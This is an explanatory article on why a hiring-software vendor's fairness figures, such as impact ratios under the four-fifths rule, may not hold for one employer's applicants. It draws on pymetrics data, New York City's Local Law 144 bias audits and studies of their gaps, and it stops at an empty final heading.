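# Why a vendor's fairness results may not hold for one employer's applicants

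## What a vendor's fairness evaluation measures

Algorithmic screening is the use of software to score or rank job applicants before a recruiter looks at them. Many employers buy the software from a vendor, which usually supplies figures on how often applicants of each sex and racial group pass. Those figures mostly come from people who applied to the vendor's earlier customers. The employer will use the software on a different group, its own applicant pool, meaning the people who apply to its jobs in a given period, so the vendor's figures may not carry over.

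### How employers use a screening tool

The practice of pymetrics, a company that sold game-based assessments, is unusually well documented. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from the company covering about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022.

The employer sent each applicant to the pymetrics platform to play 12 or 16 online games, which were meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. A model turned the record of play into a score between 0 and 1. Applicants who scored above a cut-off, usually 0.5, got a "recommend" and the others got a "do not recommend". On average, about 58% of applications got a "recommend". Recruiters then decided whom to interview, and they were unlikely to consider anyone the model had not recommended. The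 average position drew 2,404 applications, too many to read, so Bommasani and colleagues treat "do not recommend" as a rejection.

Employers used the scores in different ways. Some split the "recommend" group into two tiers, and others saw applicants sorted into five. Many screening tools produce a ranked list instead, so the cut-off is wherever the recruiter stops reading, which can change from one job to the next. Pymetrics also trained models separately for each client, using at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role and teaching the model to tell them from random profiles in the pymetrics database. Some positions shared a model, but a single fairness figure for pymetrics still averages over 555 models.

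### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool passes. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group, so the group with the highest rate has a ratio of 1. In an example from *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), an employer selects 30% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, so the impact ratio for Black applicants is 30/60, or 0.50.

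US practice compares groups' selection rates against a threshold ratio of 0.8, set by the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. According to the EEOC (2024), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, the authorities generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact under these guidelines. Adverse impact means a substantially lower selection rate for a protected group, whatever the employer intended. An employer can still justify a selection procedure with adverse impact by showing that it is valid for the job.

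The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, and the guidelines allow exceptions. A ratio above 0.8 can count as adverse impact if the difference is both statistically and practically significant. A ratio below 0.8 may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting has made a group's applicants unlike its usual applicants. If an employer's own numbers point to adverse impact but are too small to be reliable, the authorities may consider results from a longer period, or results from elsewhere if others used the procedure "in the same manner in similar circumstances". An employer would want to know whether both of those conditions hold before relying on a vendor's figures for any purpose, and neither is easy to check.

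The EEOC has proposed to rescind the guidelines. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that a final rule was planned for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Rescission would not change the statute behind adverse-impact claims, as SHRM, an association for human-resources professionals, noted in August 2026. The impact ratio also appears outside the guidelines, in New York City's audit law.

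Pymetrics looks fine in aggregate on this measure. Bommasani and colleagues calculated these selection rates for applicants who stated their race: 58.3% for White, 56.8% for Hispanic, 53.3% for Asian and 52.5% for Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90.

### Measures that need to know who would have done the job well

Selection rates do not show whether the tool's decisions were correct. For example, two groups might each have 100 applicants, 50 of whom would do the job well. If the tool passes 50 people from each group, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if 40 of the 50 it passes from group A would do well, and only 25 of the 50 from group B, the tool is no better than random selection for group B. It rejects 50% of the good applicants in group B and 20% of those in group A.

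That difference is an error-rate gap: a difference between groups in how often the tool wrongly rejects or wrongly passes people. One common version compares true positive rates (TPR), where the TPR is the share of people who would succeed whom the tool passes. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, gives it as the equal opportunity difference:

$$EOD = TPR_{disadv} - TPR_{priv}$$

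If group B is the disadvantaged group, this comes to 50% − 80%, or −30 percentage points.

Calibration is a related idea. A tool is calibrated across groups if a given score implies the same chance of success in each of them:

$$\Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{score}=s, A) = \Pr(\text{success} \mid \text{score}=s, B) \quad \text{for every } s$$

The tool in the example also fails here, at least if its only scores are pass and fail, because a pass means an 80% chance of success for someone in group A and a 50% chance for someone in group B.

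A tool can also have a low impact ratio without making any mistakes. Suppose 60 of the 100 applicants in group A and 40 of the 100 in group B would do the job well, and the tool selects exactly those applicants. It has no error-rate gap and perfect calibration, but its impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which is below the four-fifths line. So a tool with an impact ratio near 1 may still be inaccurate for some applicants, and a low ratio does not establish that a tool makes more mistakes about one group.

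Most hiring audits don't report error rates, largely because nobody has the data. An employer learns how well someone does the job only if it hires them, so it has no outcomes for the applicants the tool wrongly rejected, who matter most for an error-rate gap. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), auditors at the firm Eticas, say they understand why audits use the impact ratio, since it can be computed for a tool in live use without knowing any true outcomes. But they consider it limited and misleading as the only test of fairness.

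A vendor can use a proxy for success in place of the missing data, but the error rates are then only as meaningful as the proxy. The pymetrics models learned to tell a client's current employees from random profiles. An error rate measured against those labels would show how well a model recognises people who play the games like current staff, which is different from how well it predicts who would do the job well. Bommasani and colleagues did not test whether the game scores predict performance.

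The law adds little pressure to go further. New York City's rules require a bias audit to calculate selection rates by race or ethnicity and by sex, according to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) lists the other required figures: impact ratios, median scores and "scoring rates" (for tools that give a score rather than a pass or fail). An auditor may examine more but does not have to.

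### Why the figures do not belong to the tool alone

Each of these figures describes a tool used with a particular cut-off on a particular set of people, though vendors' summaries often make the figures look like fixed properties of the tool.

The cut-off is the easiest to see. Suppose scores in two groups follow bell curves of the same width, with group B's average slightly lower, by 0.15 standard deviations. The impact ratio then depends on how selective the employer is:

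| Share of group A passed | Share of group B passed | Impact ratio for group B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 87% | 0.97 |
| 58% | 52% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 16% | 0.80 |
| 10% | 7.6% | 0.76 |

Every row has the same tool and the same applicants. The ratio is a comfortable 0.90 when the cut-off passes a little over half of applicants, as at pymetrics, but 0.76 when an employer interviews only the top tenth. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and the ratio does not always fall as the cut-off rises.

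The gap between groups' selection rates can even change direction when the cut-off changes. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports selection rates for job candidates rated by a language model, counting candidates as selected if they scored at least 3, 4 or 5. Black and Hispanic applicants passed more often than White applicants when the cut-off was 5, but less often when it was 4. The estimates at the top cut-off are imprecise, so the reversal may be partly noise, but either result seen alone would give the opposite impression from the other. The Uniform Guidelines similarly caution that evidence good enough to support using a procedure as a pass/fail screen may not be enough to support ranking people with it.

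The results depend just as much on which people are evaluated. A tool might pass 70% of applicants with relevant experience and 40% of those without, whichever group they belong to. At an employer where half of each group's applicants have experience, both groups pass at 55% and the impact ratio is 1.0. At another employer, where 80% of group A's applicants and 40% of group B's have experience, group A passes at 64% and group B at 52%. The ratio falls to 0.81, even though the tool still treats equally experienced people alike. Because differences between applicants can produce such gaps, the researchers who tested the language model could not say without further evidence whether the gaps they measured came from bias in the model or from differences between the groups of applicants.

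The scoring rate depends, by definition, on who is in the sample. ADP TotalSource (2026), a human-resources services provider, describes it as the share of a group's members who score above the sample's median. The same score can therefore count as a success in a weak applicant pool and a failure in a strong one.

Error rates and calibration can also differ between employers. Moving the cut-off changes how many good applicants the tool turns away. A tool calibrated across many employers combined may not be calibrated at one of them, because employers differ in what they count as success and in how many of their applicants would achieve it.

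A published figure is therefore hard to use without a description of how the vendor calculated it. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) proposes nine items that every audit report should contain, including the selection rule, any eligibility filter and the tie-breaking method.

### An employer with 400 applicants

Suppose a vendor reports an impact ratio of 0.90, calculated from many employers' data. This is realistic, since it matches the lowest of the pooled pymetrics ratios. One employer has 400 applicants a year, including 60 for one job, and wants to know whether the ratio holds for its applicants. If it does, the tool clears the four-fifths threshold of 0.80. If the true ratio for these applicants is closer to 0.75, the tool falls below the threshold, and the employer couldn't tell from the vendor's report.

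There are several reasons to doubt that the figure carries over:

- The 0.90 is an average over many jobs, and some may be far below it: when Bommasani and colleagues looked at each pymetrics position separately, 10.6% showed adverse impact against Black applicants.
- The employer's applicants may differ from the vendor's in experience, schooling or anything else that affects the score.
- The employer may use a stricter cut-off than the one behind the vendor's figure, or work down a ranked list.
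- The model may not be the same one, if the vendor trains a new model for each client or job.
- True impact ratios may vary from one employer to another for reasons that nobody recorded.
- The employer's own numbers may be too small to show whether its ratio is different.
- The vendor's figure may leave out a large share of applicants, as it would at pymetrics, where about 60% had no recorded race.
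- The figure covers only one step of hiring, and *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found five disparities along the way in a process whose overall result looked even (women were 51.5% of the people registered and 49.8% of those hired).

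## Reading the vendor's report: lessons from New York City's published audits

New York City requires some employers to publish the kind of fairness report that a vendor might otherwise show only to its customers. Researchers have collected more than a hundred of these audits, and an employer should check any vendor's report for the problems found in them.

### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which took effect in July 2023 after delays, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" to screen people for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and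 each day of use counts as a separate violation.

The audit is mostly arithmetic. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. These ratios are based on selection rates or, for tools that give scores, scoring rates. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool without breaking this particular law.

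These duties fall on the employer, although the vendor often holds the data. Some vendors hire an auditor themselves and post the report, and the city's rules let an employer meet the publication duty by linking to another website. One vendor report can therefore serve many employers.

### Whose records an audit may use

An auditor must normally use "historical data", meaning records from one or more employers' actual use of the tool. An employer may rely on an audit of other employers' records only if it also gave the auditor its own records or if it has never used the tool.

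The rule includes three examples. An employer about to use a tool for the first time can rely on an audit based entirely on other employers' applicants. An employment agency that has used a tool for six months, but has too few records for its own audit, can rely on a pooled audit if it provides those six months of records. An employer with three years of plentiful records can choose between a pooled audit that includes them and an audit of only its own records.

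The alternative is "test data", meaning any data other than historical data, such as data on made-up applicants. An employer may rely on test data only if there is too little historical data for "a statistically significant bias audit", and the summary must explain how the auditor obtained or generated the test data.

The requirement to contribute records is a weak safeguard for the employer's own applicants, because the rule sets no minimum for the employer's share of the pool. Suppose the employer with 400 applicants a year adds its records to a pool of 40,000. Everywhere else the tool passes 60% of group A and 54% of group B, for an impact ratio of 0.90. At this employer it passes 60% and 45%, for a ratio of 0.75. If the mix of groups is the same everywhere, adding the employer's records lowers group B's pooled selection rate from 54% to 53.9%, and the published ratio is still 0.90.

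### The city's own worked example

The city illustrates the calculations with invented figures. In *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, part of the Rules of the City of New York, an employer asks a vendor for an audit of a tool that screens résumés, and the vendor gives an auditor records from several employers. The results by race and ethnicity are:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
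| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Asian | 616 | 302 | 49% | 0.95 |
| Two or more races | 213 | 96 | 45% | 0.87 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 119 | 52 | 44% | 0.85 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |

No ratio here is below 0.8, and the ratio for women compared with men is 0.98.

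The example also breaks the results down into 14 combinations of sex and race. One of these groups, Native American or Alaska Native women, is below the four-fifths line. The tool selected 7 of the 17 women in this group, for a ratio of 0.79. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. The group makes up less than 2% of the data, so an auditor may leave out its ratio. But the summary must still give the group's number of applicants and selection rate, so a reader can calculate the ratio.

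It's worth checking whether a report's tables agree with each other, because the city's don't. In the breakdown by race and sex, the tool selected 90 of 205 Hispanic men and 82 of 190 Hispanic women, for a total of 172 of 395. The table by race has 204 of 408. The 13 extra applicants could be people of unknown sex, but 13 people can't account for 32 extra selections. With the counts from the breakdown by race and sex, the ratio for Hispanic applicants would be 0.84 instead of 0.97.

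In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) found published audits in which some selection rates did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied, as listed in the same table. Rounding could explain some of the mismatches, but it may not explain all of them.

The city's table also doesn't identify the employers, the jobs, the cut-off or the dates. A published summary must include the "source and explanation of the data", but the rule doesn't specify what the explanation must cover.

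### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit that employers, vendors or auditors published between July 2023 and early November 2024. There is no central register, so the search took hundreds of hours. They found 44 reports from 31 organisations. Many covered more than one tool or job, and the researchers counted 116 separate audits.

Three-quarters of the reports (75%) used historical data and 16% used test data. For the remaining 9%, the researchers couldn't tell.

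Some of the test data was useless for judging the tool. In at least one audit, a standard random-number function generated the applicants' scores. Random scores give every group the same chance of passing, so with enough made-up applicants the impact ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does. Another audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate. A third used only test data and showed all its results as green on a dashboard with green, yellow and red markers.

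About half of the audits (53%) had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is less alarming than it sounds, because an audit can have more than 20 ratios, some of them for very small groups. The city's own example would count towards the 53% because of the ratio for its 17 Native American or Alaska Native women. Of the individual breakdowns within audits (by sex, by race, and by the two combined), 23% included a ratio below 0.8. None of the low ratios came from a breakdown by sex alone. In 41% of the breakdowns with a low ratio, the tool passed a non-White group at less than four-fifths of the rate for a White group. The others showed no clear pattern in which group did badly or which group it was compared with.

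Some audits don't compare each group with the group that has the highest rate, as the city's definition requires. In 54% of audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible under that definition. Suppose a report compares every group with White applicants and gives ratios of 1.10 for Asian applicants and 0.85 for Black applicants. Both may look fine, but compared with the highest group, the ratio for Black applicants is 0.85/1.10, or 0.77. If all the ratios share one comparison group, a reader can correct them by dividing each by the largest ratio in the table.

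It also helps to check what "selected" means. For two HackerRank tools, which detect plagiarism and analyse images of test-takers, being selected was the bad outcome. Gerchick and colleagues left these tools out of their analysis of the ratios because a higher selection rate was worse for a group.

### One set of figures under several employers' names

The reports on tools from HireVue, which sells video-interview and assessment software, show what a multi-employer audit can look like from outside. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted a report by the same auditor, DCI Consulting Group. When Gerchick and colleagues combined the results into one dataset, they found what they call "silent duplicates", rows from different employers with the same tool, group and number of applicants, and the same ratio or dates. For instance, some of the results by gender in Pfizer's 2023 report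 also appear in Burlington's 2023 report on tools for hiring interns and new graduates.

They think it likely that the four companies' reports include results from the same underlying analyses, although they couldn't establish the cause of every match. Pooled data would be an innocent explanation, since the City of New York said when it adopted the rule that several employers could rely on the same audit if they contributed whatever historical data they had. But identical figures can't describe both Pfizer's applicants alone and Burlington's alone. Gerchick and colleagues found that a reader often couldn't tell how much of an audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

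The HireVue reports do give results for more than one cut-off, which other vendors should copy. HireVue's tools sorted applicants into tiers. Burlington's report on tools for hiring allocation analysts gives one set of results with the cut-off just below the top tier and another with it just below the second of the three tiers. An employer that interviews only the top tier can use the first set and ignore the second.

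The reports are less helpful on the choice of comparison group. Most of the audits with ratios above 1 were DCI's audits of HireVue tools for these four companies. DCI described how it had combined the data, and under its method the comparison group didn't always have the highest selection rate.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Many applicants don't state their race or sex. Of the 116 audits, 83% reported that this information was missing for some applicants, and several audits left out far more people than they counted. City rules require the auditor to report how many people's race or sex is unknown, but not how many of them the tool selected.

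A reader can still work out how much the missing people could matter. Let *x* be the number of applicants of unknown race. Gerchick and colleagues suppose that all of them belong to the group in question, and that the tool selected either none or all of them. The group's true selection rate must then lie between two limits:

$$\frac{\text{selected}}{\text{applicants} + x} \;\le\; \text{selection rate} \;\le\; \frac{\text{selected} + x}{\text{applicants} + x}$$

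Dividing both limits by the highest group's reported selection rate gives limits for the impact ratio.

The city's worked example has 250 people of unknown sex or race. For simplicity, this calculation assumes that race is missing for all of them. The tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a reported ratio of 0.84 to the White selection rate of 51.7%. If all 250 were Black and the tool rejected every one, the selection rate for Black applicants would be 170/640, or 26.6%, and the ratio would be 0.51. If the tool selected all 250, the rate would be 420/640, or 65.6%, and the ratio would be 1.27.

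The applicants who leave the question blank probably don't all belong to one group. A milder assumption is that they have the same racial mix as the known applicants. About 15% of the known applicants in the example are Black, so about 38 of the 250 unknown applicants would be too. Their results are still unknown, so the lower limit is now 170/428, or 39.7%, which gives a ratio of 0.77.

| Group | Reported ratio | Limits if all 250 belong to this group | Limits if the 250 have the same mix as known applicants |
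| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asian | 0.95 | 0.67 to 1.23 | 0.86 to 1.04 |
| Black or African American | 0.84 | 0.51 to 1.27 | 0.77 to 0.94 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 0.85 | 0.12 to 1.78 | 0.77 to 0.95 |

So even when demographic data is missing for fewer than one applicant in ten, two of these three groups could fall below the four-fifths line under the milder assumption. In the extreme case, the result for the smallest group could take almost any value.

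Across the real audits that disclosed how many people were missing, 70% of impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the extreme case, and 28% could be under the milder assumption. These percentages are the share of published ratios for which a result below 0.8 can't be ruled out, not estimates of how many tools have adverse impact. Even the 28% allows for the tool having rejected every missing member of the group, which would be very unusual. Some of the 70% also comes from tiny groups like the one in the last row of the table. However, Gerchick and colleagues concluded from earlier research on demographic data that the missing people were unlikely to have the same demographic mix as the known ones.

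The milder assumption leads to a shortcut. The lower limit is the reported ratio multiplied by the share of applicants whose group is known:

$$\text{lower limit} = \text{reported ratio} \times (1 - \text{share unknown})$$

A reported ratio of 0.90 could therefore be below 0.80 once more than 11% of applicants are unknown. At pymetrics, where about 60% of applicants had no recorded race, the lower limit for a ratio of 0.90 would be 0.36. That is too low to be a realistic estimate, but the 0.90 figure depends heavily on the unknown applicants being much like the others.

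The vendor can narrow these limits by disclosing how many of the unknown applicants the tool selected, which Gerchick and colleagues recommend that audits report. Suppose it selected 118 of the 250 in the city's example. Only the 132 it rejected could then lower a group's selection rate. In the worst case, all 132 are Black, and the ratio for Black applicants is 0.63 instead of 0.51. The margin is still wide, but the vendor already has the number and could report it without collecting more data.

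Guessing missing demographic data is worse than leaving it missing. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other experts working under the law. Some described auditors inferring race and sex from applicants' names, which the interviewees understood the city to prohibit. One described a client that had no gender data and assumed a 50/50 split because that is roughly the split in the US population.

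### Which audits the public gets to see

The published audits are probably not a representative sample of all audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, as a job seeker might. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Some employers had posted the same report as their vendor, so the 18 employers had posted only 13 different reports.

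The other 373 employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Each employer makes that judgement itself, so two employers with the same tool can reach different answers. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

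Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the earlier study were below 0.8, while the later study found that 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Most of the difference may come from the first study counting ratios and the second counting audits. A full audit like the city's example contains 23 ratios. If each independently had a 2.3% chance (9 in 386) of being below 0.8, about 42% of audits would have at least one low ratio. This comparison is only rough, because the ratios in one audit aren't independent and the two samples differ.

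There is also some evidence that employers hold back bad results. Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it, and Wright and colleagues report the same from those interviews. Some auditors also believed that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer took down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, and the researchers couldn't determine why. An employer may well decide that a fine for not publishing is less risky than giving evidence to someone who might sue. None of this shows how much withholding skews the published results, and plenty of published audits contain low ratios. But a vendor choosing which results to show customers has a similar incentive to leave out bad ones.

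Selection can also happen inside an audit. The city gives almost no guidance on how to sample the data. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that anyone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do this. Other auditors had trouble getting records because vendors worried about revealing proprietary systems or had signed non-disclosure agreements with their clients.

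### Whether anyone checks the reports

An employer shouldn't assume that a report is sound just because the city hasn't objected to it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings. The department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls to the city's complaint line, and 75% never reached the department.

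The 17 potential violations involved audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI, which sells these audits and produced the HireVue reports. The 32 companies came from lists published by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the department had checked only companies that had already posted something. The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to commit to a full investigation of the potential violations the Comptroller had found.

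Enforcement may become stricter. In November 2026, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) described a department with a new commissioner, a larger budget and an interest in algorithmic decision-making. The duties appear unchanged. In August 2026, Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) listed the annual audit, the published summary and the notice to candidates, and mentioned no change to the rules.

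A newer law, the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026), won't fill the gaps for private employers because it orders a study of how these tools affect only the hiring of the city's own employees. It requires a report within three months of the study's completion but sets no deadline for completing the study.

### Questions to ask about any vendor report

An employer outside New York can ask a vendor the same questions, and the vendor should be able to find most of the answers easily.

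- Whose applicants are in the data? The vendor should be able to say how many employers contributed, what share of the records came from the largest one, and how many came from the employer asking, all without naming its other clients. It should also say whether the applicants were real.
- Which jobs did they apply for? Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits they collected. This matters because a pool of several jobs can hide a disparity in one of them.
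- Which cut-off do the figures use? For tools that give scores, the city's formula uses the median, so roughly half of applicants count as successes. An employer that interviews the top tenth needs the impact ratio for the top tenth. Gerchick and colleagues recommend reporting disparities at every point in the range of scores, which would cover any employer's cut-off.
- What dates do the records cover, and which version of the tool produced the scores? City rules limit the age of an audit to one year but don't limit the age of its data. The researchers found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some of these appeared to reuse data from the same period. Without a version number, they often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between one audit and the next.
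- How many applicants were of unknown race or sex, and how many of those did the tool pass? If the vendor can't answer the first part, the employer has no way of calculating how low the true ratio could be.

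## Breaking pooled results down by job and employer

Suppose a vendor's tool screens applicants for two jobs. Job A has the easier screen and attracts most of the Black applicants. Job B has the harder screen and attracts most of the White applicants.

| | White applicants passed | Black applicants passed | Impact ratio for Black applicants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Job A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) | 0.75 |
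| Job B | 120 of 400 (30%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 500 (40%) | 260 of 500 (52%) | 1.00 |

In each job, the tool passes Black applicants at less than four-fifths of the White rate. In the pooled data, White applicants pass at 0.77 of the Black rate (40/52), which is also below four-fifths. An auditor who saw only the bottom row would be concerned about White applicants and miss the lower pass rates for Black applicants within each job.

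Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A group's pooled selection rate is an average of its rates in the separate jobs, and the weights depend on where its members applied. Here 80% of Black applicants chose job A and 80% of White applicants chose job B:

$$\text{Black: } 0.8 \times 60\% + 0.2 \times 20\% = 52\%$$

$$\text{White: } 0.2 \times 80\% + 0.8 \times 30\% = 40\%$$

The pooled ratio reflects both how the tool treats people who apply for the same job and which jobs people apply for.

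Pooling can also create a disparity where there was none. In an example from Mitratech, a compliance-software company, half of the men and half of the women pass a test in 2017, and a fifth of each pass in 2018. Four times as many men as women take the test in 2017, while equal numbers take it in 2018. The pooled pass rates are 44% for men and 35% for women, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is just under 0.80.

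The paradox occurs only when jobs have different pass rates and groups apply to them in different proportions. If either condition is missing, the pooled ratio falls between the ratios for the separate jobs. That is less misleading, but it can still hide one job with a poor ratio among several with good ones.

### The pymetrics positions one by one

Pymetrics researchers had already reported an average impact ratio of 0.93 for Black applicants compared with White applicants across 60 models built for 26 employers. Bommasani and colleagues also found no impact ratio below 0.8 when they pooled all the applications. But adverse impact is assessed job by job under US guidelines, so they repeated the calculation for each position. They counted a position as having adverse impact against a group if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the difference in selection rates was statistically significant.

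| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions tested | Adverse impact, before correction | Adverse impact, after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions (after correction) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
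| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

The researchers tested only the 772 of 1,746 positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, so the 10.6% is 82 of 772. The minimum excludes positions where one or two people could swing the ratio, but 30 is still very few. If 15 of 25 White applicants pass and 2 of 5 Black applicants do, the ratio is 0.67, but the difference is far from statistically significant. Positions this small are therefore very unlikely to be among the 82, even though they are included in the 772.

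The correction deals with the opposite problem, false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, 772 tests of a perfectly even-handed tool would produce around 39 significant differences by luck, though not all of them would also have a ratio below 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which works like this for five jobs:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold (rank ÷ 5 × 0.05) | Significant after correction? |
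| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.01 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.02 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.028 | 0.03 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.04 | No |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.05 | No |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool really passed both groups at the same rate. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is within its threshold, and counts that job and every job before it as significant. Job 4 would be significant in an ordinary 5% test but is not significant in this one. On average, no more than 5% of the jobs counted as significant should be false alarms, or perhaps four of the 82 positions.

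A false alarm here means a position with no real difference. The correction doesn't establish that the other 78 or so positions have true ratios below 0.8. One of them could have a true ratio of 0.85 and a slightly lower measured ratio by chance. An employer facing a regulator may also care more about the uncorrected 17.6%, because an agency can choose individual employers to investigate, as Bommasani and colleagues note.

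The average ratio for Black applicants was 0.84 when the researchers calculated it separately for each position, compared with 0.90 in the pooled data. Some of that drop comes from how they chose the comparison group. In each position, they used the group with the highest selection rate, which will sometimes be a small group whose rate is high by chance. Even White applicants, who have the highest pooled rate, average only 0.96 on this measure. Dividing 0.84 by 0.96 gives a rough Black-to-White ratio of about 0.87, so the choice of comparison group may explain around half of the drop.

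The 82 positions received about 40,000 applications from Black applicants, or roughly 490 each, while the average tested position received 200 at most. This is partly because differences are easier to detect in positions with more applicants. But it also means that the problem affected a larger share of applicants than of positions. The 82 positions made up 10.6% of positions, but 30.7% of Black applicants applied to at least one of them. If the tool had passed Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the group with the highest pass rate, it would have recommended another 11,513 of their applications. Adverse impact against women was much less common, occurring in 1.8% of positions.

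Breaking the results down by type of job would still have hidden adverse impact in individual positions. In computing and mathematical jobs, the overall ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, yet 17% of positions had adverse impact against them even after correction. In sales, the figures were 0.94 and 3%. Architecture and engineering was the only occupational group in which any racial group's overall ratio was below 0.8, and it contained only a handful of positions. An employer should therefore ask the vendor how many people in each group applied and passed for each job, with clients' names removed if necessary.

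### The vendor's case

Pymetrics could reasonably reply that the alternatives are worse. Traditional intelligence tests typically show a gap of about one standard deviation between White and Black test-takers. If scores follow bell curves, a cut-off that passes 58% of White applicants would pass about 21% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.37. An employer that replaced pymetrics with such a test would probably increase its adverse impact.

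The company also said that it tested every model before release. In TechTarget, its founder, Frida Polli, compared this to emissions testing, where an inspector can measure a car's pollution without knowing how the engine works. In 2020 pymetrics paid a team at Northeastern University to check the claim. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes the audit. The team read the source code, examined records from seven client projects, and tried without success to make the software release a biased model by feeding it corrupted training data. Before release, a second data scientist also had to review each model, along with a checklist of more than 100 questions. The team concluded that pymetrics had passed.

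The payment warrants some caution but doesn't justify dismissing the audit. Pymetrics paid Northeastern University in full before seeing the findings, and the auditors kept the right to publish bad results. They posted the contract and budget on the university's *Algorithm Audits* page. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, although the outside team wrote the original report alone.

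The more important limitation is that pymetrics tested its models mostly on people who had applied to other employers. Before releasing a model, pymetrics ran it on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players, chosen to include equal proportions of each racial and sex group. The impact ratio in that group had to be at least 0.8 at two cut-offs, the 50th and 70th percentiles of scores. A model could pass this test and still have adverse impact on applicants to one bank's graduate scheme.

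*Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, a report to the company by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, says that the process "does result in models that conform to the four-fifths rule". In their paper, Wilson and colleagues warn that the bias assessments may be flawed if the reference group doesn't resemble the people who actually apply, so the result may not hold for a particular employer's applicants, though an employer might easily read it that way. They were somewhat reassured by the group's variety (players from 191 countries) and by pymetrics's promise to recheck models on real applicants and replace any that failed. But the audit didn't cover that later checking, or whether the games measure anything relevant to a job.

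Both studies can therefore be right. If every model did pass its test before release, the low ratios in the 82 positions must come mostly from what happened afterwards. An obvious possible cause is that the applicants differed from the vendor's reference group. This is some of the best evidence that a vendor's result may not hold for one employer's applicants. It isn't conclusive, because the auditors saw only a few models and pymetrics customised its process for some clients.

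Fairness results also depend on the cut-off. The auditors had full data for only one project, and its model met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. An employer that interviewed only the top tenth of applicants would have used a cut-off that pymetrics didn't normally test.

### How far the pymetrics result goes

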